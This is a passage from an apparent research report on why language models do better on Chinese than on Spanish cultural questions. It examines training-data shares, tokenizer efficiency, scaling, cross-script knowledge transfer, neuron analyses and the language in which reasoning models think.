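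To find out whether the matching language was responsible, Eriksson and colleagues asked models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. For three of the four models, estimates differed more between countries when the questions were in each country's own language than when they were in English. But the extra differences didn't reliably match those in the survey. Using Arabic also didn't help any model recover the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Spanish may have the same problem, because the language alone doesn't show whether a question is about Peru or Spain.

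*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stereotypes from the United States, the Netherlands and China, and found that they did better in 9 of 12 settings when the prompt was not in the culture's main language.

In MultiNRC, translating the cultural questions into English also raised the average score slightly, by 1.4 points for Chinese and 3.5 points for Spanish. These questions require several steps of reasoning, so a model's general command of the language may matter more than it does for questions about snacks and school hours.

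These findings can be reconciled because a comparison between English and the local language measures P + K, plus any loss from translation. The model scores higher in the local language when that language's advantage in retrieving knowledge outweighs the model's weaker command of it. Which effect is larger can depend on the model, the language and the task.

### Splitting the Chinese–Spanish gap

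The same reasoning applies to Spanish where the same cultural questions also exist in English. In the table, the language part is the number of percentage points by which the gap shrinks when both sets of questions are in English. The rest of the gap could be due to cultural knowledge or to harder questions.

| Test and models | Gap | Language part | Knowledge or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNRC, average of 14 models and settings | +10.7 | +2.0 | +8.7 |
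| MultiNRC, original DeepSeek-R1 | +39.4 | +11.9 | +27.5 |
| MultiNRC, DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 | +27.3 | +19.4 | +7.9 |
| BLEnD, China and Spain, six teams | +3.0 | −2.9 | +5.9 |
| BLEnD, Taiwan and Ecuador, GPT-4.1 | +10.2 | +12.8 | −2.6 |

The MultiNRC average and the results of the six BLEnD teams suggest that models know less about Spanish-speaking cultures, or that the questions about them are harder. Harder questions are a less likely explanation in BLEnD, because its questions are the same for every country. The results for GPT-4.1 and the newer DeepSeek-R1 point to a language problem, since both models do far better on the Spanish questions when they are given in English. The original DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had both problems, although the margins of error for single models in MultiNRC are wide.

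*CultureScope* does not support either a language or a cultural-knowledge explanation, because its English questions are not translations of the Spanish ones. The SAGE results with explanations suggest that missing concepts are not the whole cause, but they don't show whether the model's Spanish is weak or the Spanish questions are harder.

The language part of the shortfall can have two sources, weak general proficiency in Spanish and difficulty retrieving knowledge when asked in Spanish. Culture-free questions in both languages would separate the two, and Ying and colleagues report a few such results. They gave three small models the same mathematics problems in three languages and measured the percentage of correct answers.

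| Model | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.1 | 60.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3 | 80.3 | 71.1 |

In log-odds, the average culture-free gap is −0.43 for Chinese and −0.55 for Spanish. Gemma and Qwen did better in Chinese than in Spanish, but Llama did better in Spanish. The test has 250 problems per language, and only Qwen's 9-point difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. A general weakness in Spanish could explain part of the gap for Qwen, but Llama shows no sign of one.

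Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shows no weakness in the Spanish language itself. It scored 82 on everyday questions about the United States in both Chinese and Spanish. It scored 76 on questions about China in Chinese and 81 on questions about Spain in Spanish, the reverse of the usual order. The Chinese and Spanish figures may come from slightly different prompts.

Ying and colleagues also compare scores on different countries while keeping the language Spanish. On average, their eight models scored 68.1 on Spain and 72.9 on the United States. Weak Spanish can't easily explain this, since it should lower both scores. The likelier reason is that the models contain more knowledge of American life than of life in Spain. The difference was about 1 point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but 8.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.6 for Llama-3-8B.

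## How much do training data, the developer's country and model size explain?

Chinese and Spanish make up similar shares of the public web, so the web alone can't explain a gap of 15 or 20 points. The developer's selection of training data from the web might explain it, and there is decent indirect evidence of this for DeepSeek. The developer's country seems to matter mainly by influencing this selection. There is less evidence on model size, and it is mixed.

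### Chinese and Spanish on the web

Developers often start a training corpus from Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (2026), a test covering 30 languages, reports that 4.99 percent of pages in the March 2026 crawl were in Chinese, 4.66 percent in Spanish and 41.06 percent in English. Chinese has about 1.1 billion speakers and Spanish 560 million, so Spanish has nearly twice as many pages per speaker. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives shares of 5.6 percent for Chinese and 4.4 percent for Spanish.

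These figures come from a language detector that Common Crawl runs only on HTML pages, and they count each page under its main language. They leave out PDF files, which can be a large source of text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers extracted trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents.

Other ways of counting give very different ratios. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* has separate estimates for the whole web and for the million most visited sites. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, has figures for FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of web text in languages other than English. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl has gathered since 2016. The last row of the table is about Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, and comes from the same paper as the 5.6 and 4.4 percent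 figures.

| What is counted | Chinese | Spanish | Chinese ÷ Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages, March 2026 | 4.99% | 4.66% | 1.1 |
| FineWeb-2 documents | 12.66% | 8.88% | 1.4 |
| Pages on the whole web | 19.04% | 7.70% | 2.5 |
| Pages on the million most visited sites | 2.77% | 6.36% | 0.4 |
| News articles since 2016 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face datasets, by size | 1.0% | 0.2% | 5 |

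Spanish is ahead of Chinese on popular sites and far ahead in news, but Chinese is ahead in ready-made datasets. Chinese datasets also account for 1.7 percent of all downloads, compared with 0.1 percent for Spanish ones. About a third of the volume on Hugging Face is in multilingual datasets, which presumably contain both languages, so the true ratio there may be closer to even.

### From a crawl to a training corpus

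Developers drop some text, keep samples of some, and repeat the parts they value most. The share of language i in the finished corpus is

shareᵢ = wᵢnᵢ / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

where n is the number of tokens available in a language and w is how many times, on average, the developer uses each one. A weight of 0.1 means keeping a tenth of the text, and a weight of 2 means going through all of it twice. If Chinese and Spanish start out equal, a developer who gives Chinese a weight of 2 and Spanish a weight of 0.1 ends up with 20 times as much Chinese.

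Weights like these are common. *Apertus* used only the best 10 or 33 percent of FineWeb-2 documents in 20 high-resource languages, including Chinese and Spanish. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024), a paper on a faster design for language models, used its academic texts about one and a half times in training but less than half of its computer code.

Of the 2,026 billion tokens in that paper's corpus, 743 billion are English, 555 billion are Chinese, 689 billion are code and 39 billion, or 1.9 percent, are in all other languages combined. Even if all 39 billion were Spanish, the corpus would have 14 times as much Chinese as Spanish. By comparison, Common Crawl has 1.1 times as many Chinese pages as Spanish ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a corpus whose only components are English and Chinese, in a ratio of four to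 one.

Both are research models, and neither appears in the cultural tests. They do show how little the web's proportions constrain a developer.

### What the large developers disclose

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that English and Chinese make up the majority of the 14.8-trillion-token corpus, but gives no percentages. The developers expanded coverage "beyond English and Chinese" after the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, which implies that V2's data was even more concentrated on those two languages. The choice of benchmarks suggests the same priorities, since the report's comparison of base models has a Chinese section with six tests but no test for Spanish alone.

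DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model as V3, so it inherits this mixture. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* lists 66,000 pairs of answers used in further training to teach the model which replies are helpful, and 106,000 prompts for safety, but doesn't give the number in Spanish.

Alibaba is no more specific. It doubled the amount of training text for Qwen3 and raised the number of languages from 29 to 119, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't give the share of Chinese or Spanish in its description of the data. The number of languages doesn't show how much Spanish the data contains, because a developer can add 90 languages without adding any Spanish text.

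A model's dictionary of tokens gives some indication of its training data, because developers build it from a sample of text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) counts about 35,000 Chinese tokens among the 130,000 in the dictionary that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share, or 27 percent. GLM4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has about 28,000 out of 150,000, or 19 percent. For Llama 3, Meta added 28,000 tokens for languages other than English to an existing dictionary of 100,000. These counts show that a developer planned for a language, but they can't be converted into shares of the training data, because Chinese needs thousands of tokens just for its characters, while Spanish can use many of the same word fragments as English.

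The base models' results are more informative. DeepSeek's developers ran all four models below on the same tests with the same settings. MMLU tests general knowledge in English, and CMMLU tests it in Chinese with different questions. CCPM covers classical Chinese poetry, and C3 tests Chinese reading comprehension.

| | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
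| Parameters used per token | 21 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| MMLU | 78.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU in other languages | 64.0 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| CMMLU | 84.0 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 88.8 |
| CCPM | 93.0 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 92.0 |
| C3 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

Llama 3.1 has the best score in Chinese reading comprehension, so it evidently handles the language well. But it scores 15.8 points below Qwen2.5 on CMMLU, even though the two score almost the same on MMLU. On poetry it scores 14.4 points below DeepSeek-V2, which is weaker overall and uses about one-nineteenth as many parameters per token. Llama seems to lack knowledge of Chinese subjects, most likely because it was trained on less Chinese material about them.

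The gains from V2 to V3 also fit an explanation based on training data. After the developers broadened the range of languages in the data, the score on MMLU in other languages rose by 15.4 points, compared with 8.7 on MMLU in English and 4.8 on CMMLU. The gains rank in the same order in log-odds, so the differences aren't just a result of high scores having less room to rise. But V3 is also larger and has much other new training data, and the MMLU score for other languages is pooled, so it doesn't show how much Spanish improved, if at all.

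DeepSeek-R1's weakness in Spanish extends beyond cultural tasks. On MultiNRC, Fabbri and colleagues found that the original version scored higher in Chinese than in Spanish in all four categories, by 39 points on culture, 18 on grammar, 17 on mathematics and 16 on wordplay. All four leads are larger than the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points higher in Chinese on culture but about the same in both languages on mathematics and wordplay. A model that had seen little Spanish of any kind should have results like DeepSeek-R1's. Gemini's results would fit a shortage of text about Spanish-speaking cultures better than a shortage of Spanish text in general.

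Pre-training data can't fully explain the Chinese lead, even for DeepSeek. In *CultureScope*, R1 scored 20.6 points higher on the Chinese questions than on the Spanish ones, while V3 scored only 3.1 points higher, although both models share the same base. V3's low scores on the Chinese questions may be due to a technical error. If they aren't, R1's later training or its step-by-step reasoning must have widened the gap, because R1 outscored V3 by 19.5 points in Chinese and only 2 points in Spanish.

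*CultureScope* suggests that reasoning helps only when a model has had enough relevant training text. Its cleanest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which can run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the score by 5.5 points in Chinese and 2.1 in Spanish, but with around 560 questions per language, the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance.

### The developer's country

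*The Masked Advantage* compares in-region models, whose developers are based where the language is spoken, with all others. On questions about Chinese culture, asking in Chinese instead of English raised the ability of six models from China by an average of 1.07 log-odds, compared with 0.28 for other models. With these gains, a model that answers half of the questions correctly in English would get about 74 percent right in Chinese if it came from China and 57 percent otherwise.

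The table splits this advantage into knowledge access and general proficiency. The culture-free gap measures general proficiency, and its values are calculated by subtraction. Each cell lists the result for in-region models first.

| Developers and language | Cultural gap | Knowledge-access gap | Culture-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese | +1.07 / +0.28 | +1.44 / +0.74 | −0.37 / −0.46 |
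| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | +0.82 / −0.12 | +1.25 / +0.65 | −0.43 / −0.77 |
| France, French | +0.70 / +0.38 | +1.05 / +0.75 | −0.35 / −0.37 |
| Europe, four languages | +0.23 / +0.05 | +0.64 / +0.64 | −0.41 / −0.59 |

Models from China have a 0.79 log-odds advantage, of which 0.70 comes from knowledge access. Relative to their English, they are hardly better at Chinese in general than models from elsewhere. This matches the results for Llama 3.1, which did well at reading Chinese but less well on knowledge of Chinese subjects.

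Translation losses matter less here than in the earlier comparisons because both groups of models answered the same translated questions. A loss that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's gap is subtracted from the other's.

Familiarity with the test is a more serious concern. All 1,000 Chinese cultural questions in *The Masked Advantage* come from CMMLU, a public benchmark that Chinese developers use to compare their models. If similar exam material or the questions themselves were in the training data, these developers' models would do better on the Chinese originals than on the new English translations. Some of the in-region advantage could then come from practice with Chinese exams. The samples are also small, with six models from China, three from France and two from the Emirates. DeepSeek is not among the 79 models in the study.

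The study can't show how much a developer's country affects the Chinese–Spanish gap, because it leaves out Spanish and compares each language it includes only with English. It also lists no models from Spain or Latin America.

On MultiNRC's cultural questions, the two DeepSeek versions score an average of 33 points higher in Chinese than in Spanish, compared with 7 points for the 12 American models and settings. So the developer's country matters there, but two of the American models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, also score much higher in Chinese, which DeepSeek's country and training data can't explain.

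A model from a Chinese developer does not always score higher in Chinese than in Spanish. The two Qwen models that Guo and colleagues tested on SAGE scored higher in Spanish when the prompt did not explain the concept. This is weak evidence, though, because most of those scores are below what guessing should produce.

The everyday-life quiz gives a better exception. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored only 1.6 points higher on Taiwan than on Ecuador, while the same gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 10.2 points. However, Qwen3 may not count as an in-region model for the Taiwan questions, because Alibaba is based in mainland China.

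The developer's country affects a model indirectly, by influencing which text the developer collects, who rates the answers and which tests the developer tries to do well on. An American developer that bought a large Chinese corpus could get the same result, but American companies publish too little about their data for outsiders to know whether any of them did.

### Is more text in a language enough?

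*CultureScope* includes two PolyLM models, whose developers added multilingual text to the training data. Both models did far worse than Qwen2.5 models of similar size. On Spanish-language tasks about Spanish culture, for example, PolyLM-13B scored 0.204 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.745.

The paper concludes that more data in a language does not necessarily improve cultural understanding. That may well be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. PolyLM dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the two families differ in much more than their share of multilingual text. PolyLM-7B also fails in English. The test includes multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can sometimes guess correctly, so scores this low probably mean that it often gave no usable answer. A fair test would train one copy of a model on additional Spanish text and a second copy on an equal amount of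 other text.

A better reason to doubt that volume is enough is that a lot of text may contain little about customs. The news archive has almost nine times as many articles in Spanish as in Chinese, but news is mostly about events. An article on a central bank's interest rates helps a model learn Spanish but not what people bring to a wake. People may rarely write about customs that everyone around them knows, except in guides for foreigners.

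Filtering training data for quality can also change its cultural content. A filter designed to select encyclopedic prose may discard forum posts about school lunches or family parties, which would help a model answer a quiz on everyday life. Models trained on two corpora with equal amounts of Spanish could therefore score quite differently.

### What happens as models grow

Researchers describe the effects of size and data with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. A simple version for one language is

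L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. E is the error that no model can avoid, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If Chinese and Spanish had the same constants, the difference in loss within one model would be

L_Spanish − L_Chinese = B × (1 / D_Spanish^β − 1 / D_Chinese^β).

N has dropped out. In this version, a larger model gets better at both languages by the same amount and the difference stays.

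If β in the formula is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, a language with a fourteenth as much training data as another has a data term 2.2 times as large. With almost equal shares, as in Common Crawl, the Spanish term would be only 2 percent larger than the Chinese one.

Real languages aren't so separate. They share a model's parameters, and in a small model they compete for them, so adding languages can make it worse at those it already had. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Suppose Spanish effectively gets only a fraction s of the parameters and Chinese gets all of them. The difference in loss then has an extra term,

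(A / N^α) × (1 / s^α − 1),

which does shrink as N grows. With α at 0.3, a model ten times as large would halve this term but leave the data term alone. Growth should therefore narrow a gap that comes from competition for capacity, and do much less about one that comes from missing text.

A model also learns some Spanish from English and French text, because the languages share vocabulary and grammar, so the effective amount of Spanish data is larger than the Spanish token count. This probably helps more with grammar than with knowledge of Peruvian holidays. Average loss is a poor measure of such knowledge, because whether a model knows a rare fact barely affects it.

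The measured results don't show which effect dominates. *The Masked Advantage* compares models of different sizes in four families. On cultural questions, the advantage of the local language over English rises steeply with size for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gently for Gemma 3 and hardly at all for Qwen 3. The knowledge-access gap also tends to rise with size, but in some families it peaks at a middle size, about 9 billion parameters for Qwen 3.5. So larger models seem to lose less from working in a language other than English.

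Increasing model size needn't narrow the Chinese–Spanish gap. Leaving aside differences in difficulty, the gap in log-odds is the gap when both cultures are tested in English, plus the local-language advantage of Chinese, minus that of Spanish. If the increase adds 0.3 to both advantages, the gap doesn't change.

Direct comparisons within a family are scarce. The table uses the scores from *CultureScope* and from the word game.

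| Family | Test | Gap in points, smaller → larger | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 14B | *CultureScope* | +16.8 → +12.6 | +0.91 → +0.84 |
| PolyLM, 7B → 13B | *CultureScope* | +8.4 → +12.6 | +1.00 → +0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8B → Llama 3.1, 70B | Word game | −4.5 → +12.4 | −0.20 → +1.45 |

For PolyLM, the gap widens in points but narrows in log-odds because both scores start near zero. The changes for PolyLM and Qwen2.5 are within the margin of error. Llama's change is much larger, from scoring higher on Spanish to scoring higher on Chinese, but the word game has only 48 Spanish groups and the two Llama models come from different releases. We can't add the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the series because its Chinese scores look like the result of a technical error.

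The evidence that gaps shrink in larger models is mostly indirect. On Ying and colleagues' everyday questions in Spanish, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B both scored lower on Spain than on the United States, but the gap was far smaller for GPT-4o. In *The Masked Advantage*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are among the models whose scores on culture-free questions drop least outside English. But their developers don't publish their sizes, and these models surely have more and better training data as well as more parameters.

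Size may also help with some kinds of cultural knowledge and not others. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a study of how well eight models capture similarities between countries. Researchers asked each model the same questions about 170 countries, on nine topics such as food, religion and currency, and compared the resulting patterns with what 80 people from 16 world regions expected. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than its 70-billion-parameter model, and Gemma's 2- and 9-billion-parameter models were about equal. Every model treated national dishes as being as specific to one country as a currency, missing the ingredients and habits that neighbors share. All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't measure the gap between Chinese and Spanish, but its results make it less safe to assume that a larger model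 will fix a cultural weakness.

### What "comparable parameter scale" can show

When two models have the same number of parameters, size can't explain why one scores higher. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B are the same size, yet in *CultureScope* Qwen3 scores 24 points higher than Llama3 in Chinese and 17 points higher in Spanish. These differences could come from the data, the later training or the developers' priorities.

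"Comparable" is also hard to define for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its nearest match in the table of base models is Llama 3.1 (405 billion) by total size and DeepSeek-V2 (21 billion) by active size. A claim that two models are equal in scale is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies total or active parameters.

A better experiment would train several models of the same size on corpora that differ only in their share of Spanish, then repeat this at two or three other sizes. Another version would replace general Spanish text with the same amount of text about life in Spanish-speaking countries. If the gap shrank as the share of Spanish rose, volume would be the main cause, and if it closed only in the last version, the cause would be cultural content. The models needn't be huge, since the English–Chinese corpus with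 the four-to-one ratio was used to train models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Adding Spanish to a similar series would allow a comparison that isn't possible with published models.

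## What happens inside a model that knows something in one language but not in another?

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did much better on MultiNRC's Spanish cultural questions when they were translated into English. Unless the translations made the questions easier, the model had learned what it needed but failed to use it somewhere between reading the Spanish question and writing the Spanish answer.

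### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a model, in Spanish, what people in Mexico eat on the Día de la Candelaria, or Candlemas. The usual answer is tamales. A program called a tokenizer splits the question into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation. Dozens of layers then adjust these representations one after another. Along the way, the model has to connect the holiday with the food. The last layers turn the adjusted representations into the first token of the answer, and the process repeats for the next token.

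*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of models, divides the layers into three phases. The early layers are specific to the language of the question. In the middle layers, information merges into representations that don't depend on the language, and the final layers turn these into words of a particular language. On this account, the processing of a Spanish question about Candlemas and a Chinese question about the Dragon Boat Festival differs mainly in the early and final layers.

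The division may be less clean than that. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) argues that language-specific features occur in all layers. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how five model families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. Models often used some of the same circuits for two languages, but mainly when both languages mark agreement visibly. Spanish and English do and Chinese doesn't, so a model can probably reuse more of its English grammar for Spanish than for Chinese. That should help it read a Spanish question, but it doesn't provide the cultural knowledge needed to answer it.

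The chance of a correct answer is roughly

P(correct) = P(learned) × P(recalled, if learned) × P(expressed, if recalled).

Suppose a model has learned 70 percent of the tested facts about each culture. In Chinese, it recalls 90 percent of the facts it has learned and puts 95 percent of those into acceptable words. In Spanish, it recalls 75 percent and puts 90 percent of those into acceptable words. It then scores 60 percent in Chinese and 47 percent in Spanish. These numbers are invented, but a 13-point gap can arise this way even when the model has learned the same share of facts about each culture.

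### Spanish takes more tokens in some models

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 news sentences and their professional translations. The table gives each count relative to English, so 1.43 means 43 percent more tokens than the English version. Tekken is the French company Mistral's tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Spanish | Chinese | Spanish ÷ Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
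| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Tekken | 1.26 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3 use almost the same number of tokens for Spanish. They differ on Chinese, which DeepSeek's tokenizer encodes in fewer tokens than English. Older tokenizers often used fewer tokens for Spanish than for Chinese. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that the first LLaMA tokenizer averages 61.4 tokens per Chinese sentence and 42.0 per Spanish sentence. That tokenizer's vocabulary lacked many Chinese characters, so it encoded them as bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Qwen2.5 averages 27.2 tokens per sentence for Chinese and 38.4 for Spanish.

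If splitting a language into more pieces makes a model worse at it, then based on these counts, DeepSeek and Qwen should do worse in Spanish, GPT-4o should do about equally well in both languages, and older Western models should do worse in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1's wide gaps in favor of Chinese and GPT-4o's narrow ones seem at first to fit the first two predictions.

Token counts don't explain other results. The older Mistral tokenizer needs 10 percent more tokens for Chinese than for Spanish, yet Mistral-7B scored 21 points higher in Chinese in the word game. Llama-3-8B needs more tokens for Spanish than for Chinese but did better on mathematics in Spanish. The original DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap of about 28 points on MultiNRC when both sets of questions were in English, which removed any disadvantage from being written in Spanish or Chinese.

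*The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five subjects across a wider range of languages, with a focus on African ones, and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons. But text in languages with little training data also tends to split into more tokens, so the lack of data could explain both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) cites earlier work showing that fewer tokens do not by themselves make a better model.

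An efficient tokenizer also doesn't prove that a developer used a lot of text in a language. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter reduced the French token count from about 1.8 times the English count to 1.17 times, and adding more French after that made little difference.

Token counts matter more directly when a test limits the length of answers. *CultureScope* limits them to 1,024 tokens, and with DeepSeek's tokenizer, a Spanish answer of that length holds only about two-thirds as much content as a Chinese one. If the limit also covered the reasoning before the answer, it could have cut off Spanish responses more often. But Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason at length, also scored 17 points lower on Spanish culture in Spanish than on Chinese culture in Chinese, so the limit can't be the main reason for the gap.

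### Shared facts that a model can't always reach

Some of the best evidence that languages share stored facts comes from training models to forget. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to lose a fact in one language, and part of the loss spread to languages they had not targeted. This shouldn't happen if each language has its own store. The loss spread more to Chinese in pinyin, which uses the Latin alphabet, than to Chinese in characters, so a fact can be partly shared across languages and still depend on the script.

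In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial languages and facts to study how models come to share knowledge across languages. Some models formed shared representations across languages, while others formed separate ones. Only models with shared representations could use facts learned in one language when working in another. Which kind formed depended on how closely facts were tied to one language in the training data and how easily the model could tell the languages apart.

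Cultural knowledge has both properties to some degree. Texts about Mexican Candlemas are more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and a single character is enough to identify a text as Chinese. A model might therefore keep its knowledge of Chinese customs more separate from English than its knowledge of Mexican ones. This wouldn't make facts learned in Chinese harder to use for Chinese questions about China, but English texts about China would help with those questions less than English texts about Mexico would help with Spanish ones. This reasoning, which extrapolates from small models, predicts an advantage for Spanish.

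*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests transfer in a more realistic setting. The researchers made sure that the model saw no Persian text about certain people and things, so what it knew about them had to come from English. Its transfer score in Persian was 39.9 percent, against an estimated floor of 26.0 percent. If the floor is what the model would score with no transfer at all, then the share of the remaining facts it recovered is

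(39.9 − 26.0) / (100 − 26.0) = 19 percent.

Persian and English have different scripts, and Spanish and English share one. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, measured how much this matters in five models. They used two tests of obscure local knowledge, one of them *MultiLoKo*, in which a question from one language can also appear in others. For *MultiLoKo*, the main part of their equation for predicting whether a model is correct is

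score = 0.937 × reading score + 0.133 × same script + other terms.

The reading score measures how well the model understands texts in the query language. "Same script" is 1 if the query language and the question's original language share a script and 0 otherwise. The other terms adjust for the model and the original language. With everything else equal, a shared script raises accuracy by 13 percentage points, and by 12 in the second test. Once the equation includes script, whether the two languages are the same or belong to the same family makes no significant difference.

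Part of the problem is recognizing names. A model may have read about the Dragon Boat Festival food *zongzi* in English without connecting it to the characters 粽子. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the key name in its original language, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the two languages used different scripts and 0.5 points when they shared one. These gains are much smaller than the 12- or 13-point barrier, so either names explain only a little of it or the models couldn't make full use of the hint.

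If script is a barrier, a model should also lose more on Chinese questions than on Spanish ones when both are translated into English. The original DeepSeek-R1 did so on MultiNRC, where translation lowered its Chinese score and raised its Spanish one. But the six BLEnD teams lost slightly more on Spain than on China when they answered in English. Script may be a real obstacle, but it can't explain why models score lower on Spanish tasks, and other factors clearly outweigh it in some models.

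A model can also recall a fact but express it badly. *PolyFact* (2026) finds that when models get factual questions wrong in different languages, the most common failure is an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. English names in the training data help with words that are similar across languages, but they also lead models to give many answers in the wrong language. This is a plausible risk for Spanish. The word "tamales" is the same in English and Spanish, but a model that recalls the right holiday and writes "Candlemas" in a Spanish answer would get no credit from a program that accepts only "Candelaria".

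### What the neurons show

Ying and colleagues looked inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to find out why they often do better when language and culture match. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each token, and a higher number means stronger activity. As each model generated its answer, the researchers recorded the five most active neurons in each layer, which they called the key neurons.

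They then compared answers to the same question in English and in, say, Chinese. If N is the set of key neurons, the share of neurons specialized for Chinese is

share = |N in Chinese but not in English| / |N in Chinese|.

If a Chinese answer has 100 key neurons and 40 of them are also key for the English answer, the share that is key only for the Chinese answer is 60 percent. Ying and colleagues calculated this share for questions about China and for questions about the United States, and in both models it was higher for China. The same was true for Korean culture in Korean. The models did not benefit from being asked in Sundanese, an Indonesian language, and for Sundanese the share was lower when culture and language matched.

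Spanish was the exception. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model may store Spanish and English knowledge in many of the same neurons because the languages are so similar. That would agree with the research on scripts, but they did not test it separately. If Spanish does share more neurons with English, a low proportion of specialized neurons would not be a sign of poor Spanish, and the measure would be unsuitable for comparing Spanish with Chinese.

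They also counted how many different neurons were active across a set of questions. For English questions about different cultures, this count had a correlation of 0.95 with the score. However, there were at most seven cultures to compare, and the count may partly reflect what the model wrote. A model that names many different dishes would probably activate more neurons than one that answers "rice" every time, so the extra neurons could be a result of knowing more rather than the reason for a higher score.

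A stronger test is to switch neurons off. Ying and colleagues did this in Llama-3-8B, and its score on everyday questions fell sharply while its score on a science test barely changed. This is good evidence that the neurons they switched off matter for answering everyday questions. But the questions were in English and about the United States, so the test doesn't show that neurons specialized for Chinese give the model access to Chinese culture. Those neurons might only help it write the Chinese names that come up more often in answers about China. To rule this out, researchers would need to switch off the Chinese-specialized neurons, ask questions in Chinese about both countries, and check whether the answers about China get worse by more than the answers about the United States.

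### Which language a model reasons in

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often in a different language from the question. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that these models reason mostly in English or Chinese. Two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B, reasoned in one language and answered in another in more than 90 percent of the cases analyzed.

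Models often don't reason in the language they are told to use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instructed models to think in the language of the question. Qwen3-32B wrote 81 percent of its reasoning sentences in Chinese for Chinese questions, but only 1 percent in Spanish for Spanish questions.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's developers attribute the language mixing of the experimental R1-Zero to its base model's emphasis on English and Chinese. A Nature Asia press release about the published paper lists as a limitation that R1 still sometimes mixes languages and is optimized only for Chinese and English. So the developers did not optimize R1 for Spanish questions.

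To make a model reason in a particular language, Tam and colleagues wrote the first words of its reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 translated mathematics problems. The two R1 models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Chinese problems, reasoning in English → Chinese | Spanish problems, reasoning in English → Spanish |
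|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.8 → 73.6 (−5.2) | 80.2 → 46.8 (−33.4) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.4 → 89.8 (+1.4) | 88.6 → 66.4 (−22.2) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4 → 90.6 (−1.8) | 92.2 → 93.2 (+1.0) |
| Qwen3-30B | 91.4 → 89.4 (−2.0) | 91.0 → 83.8 (−7.2) |

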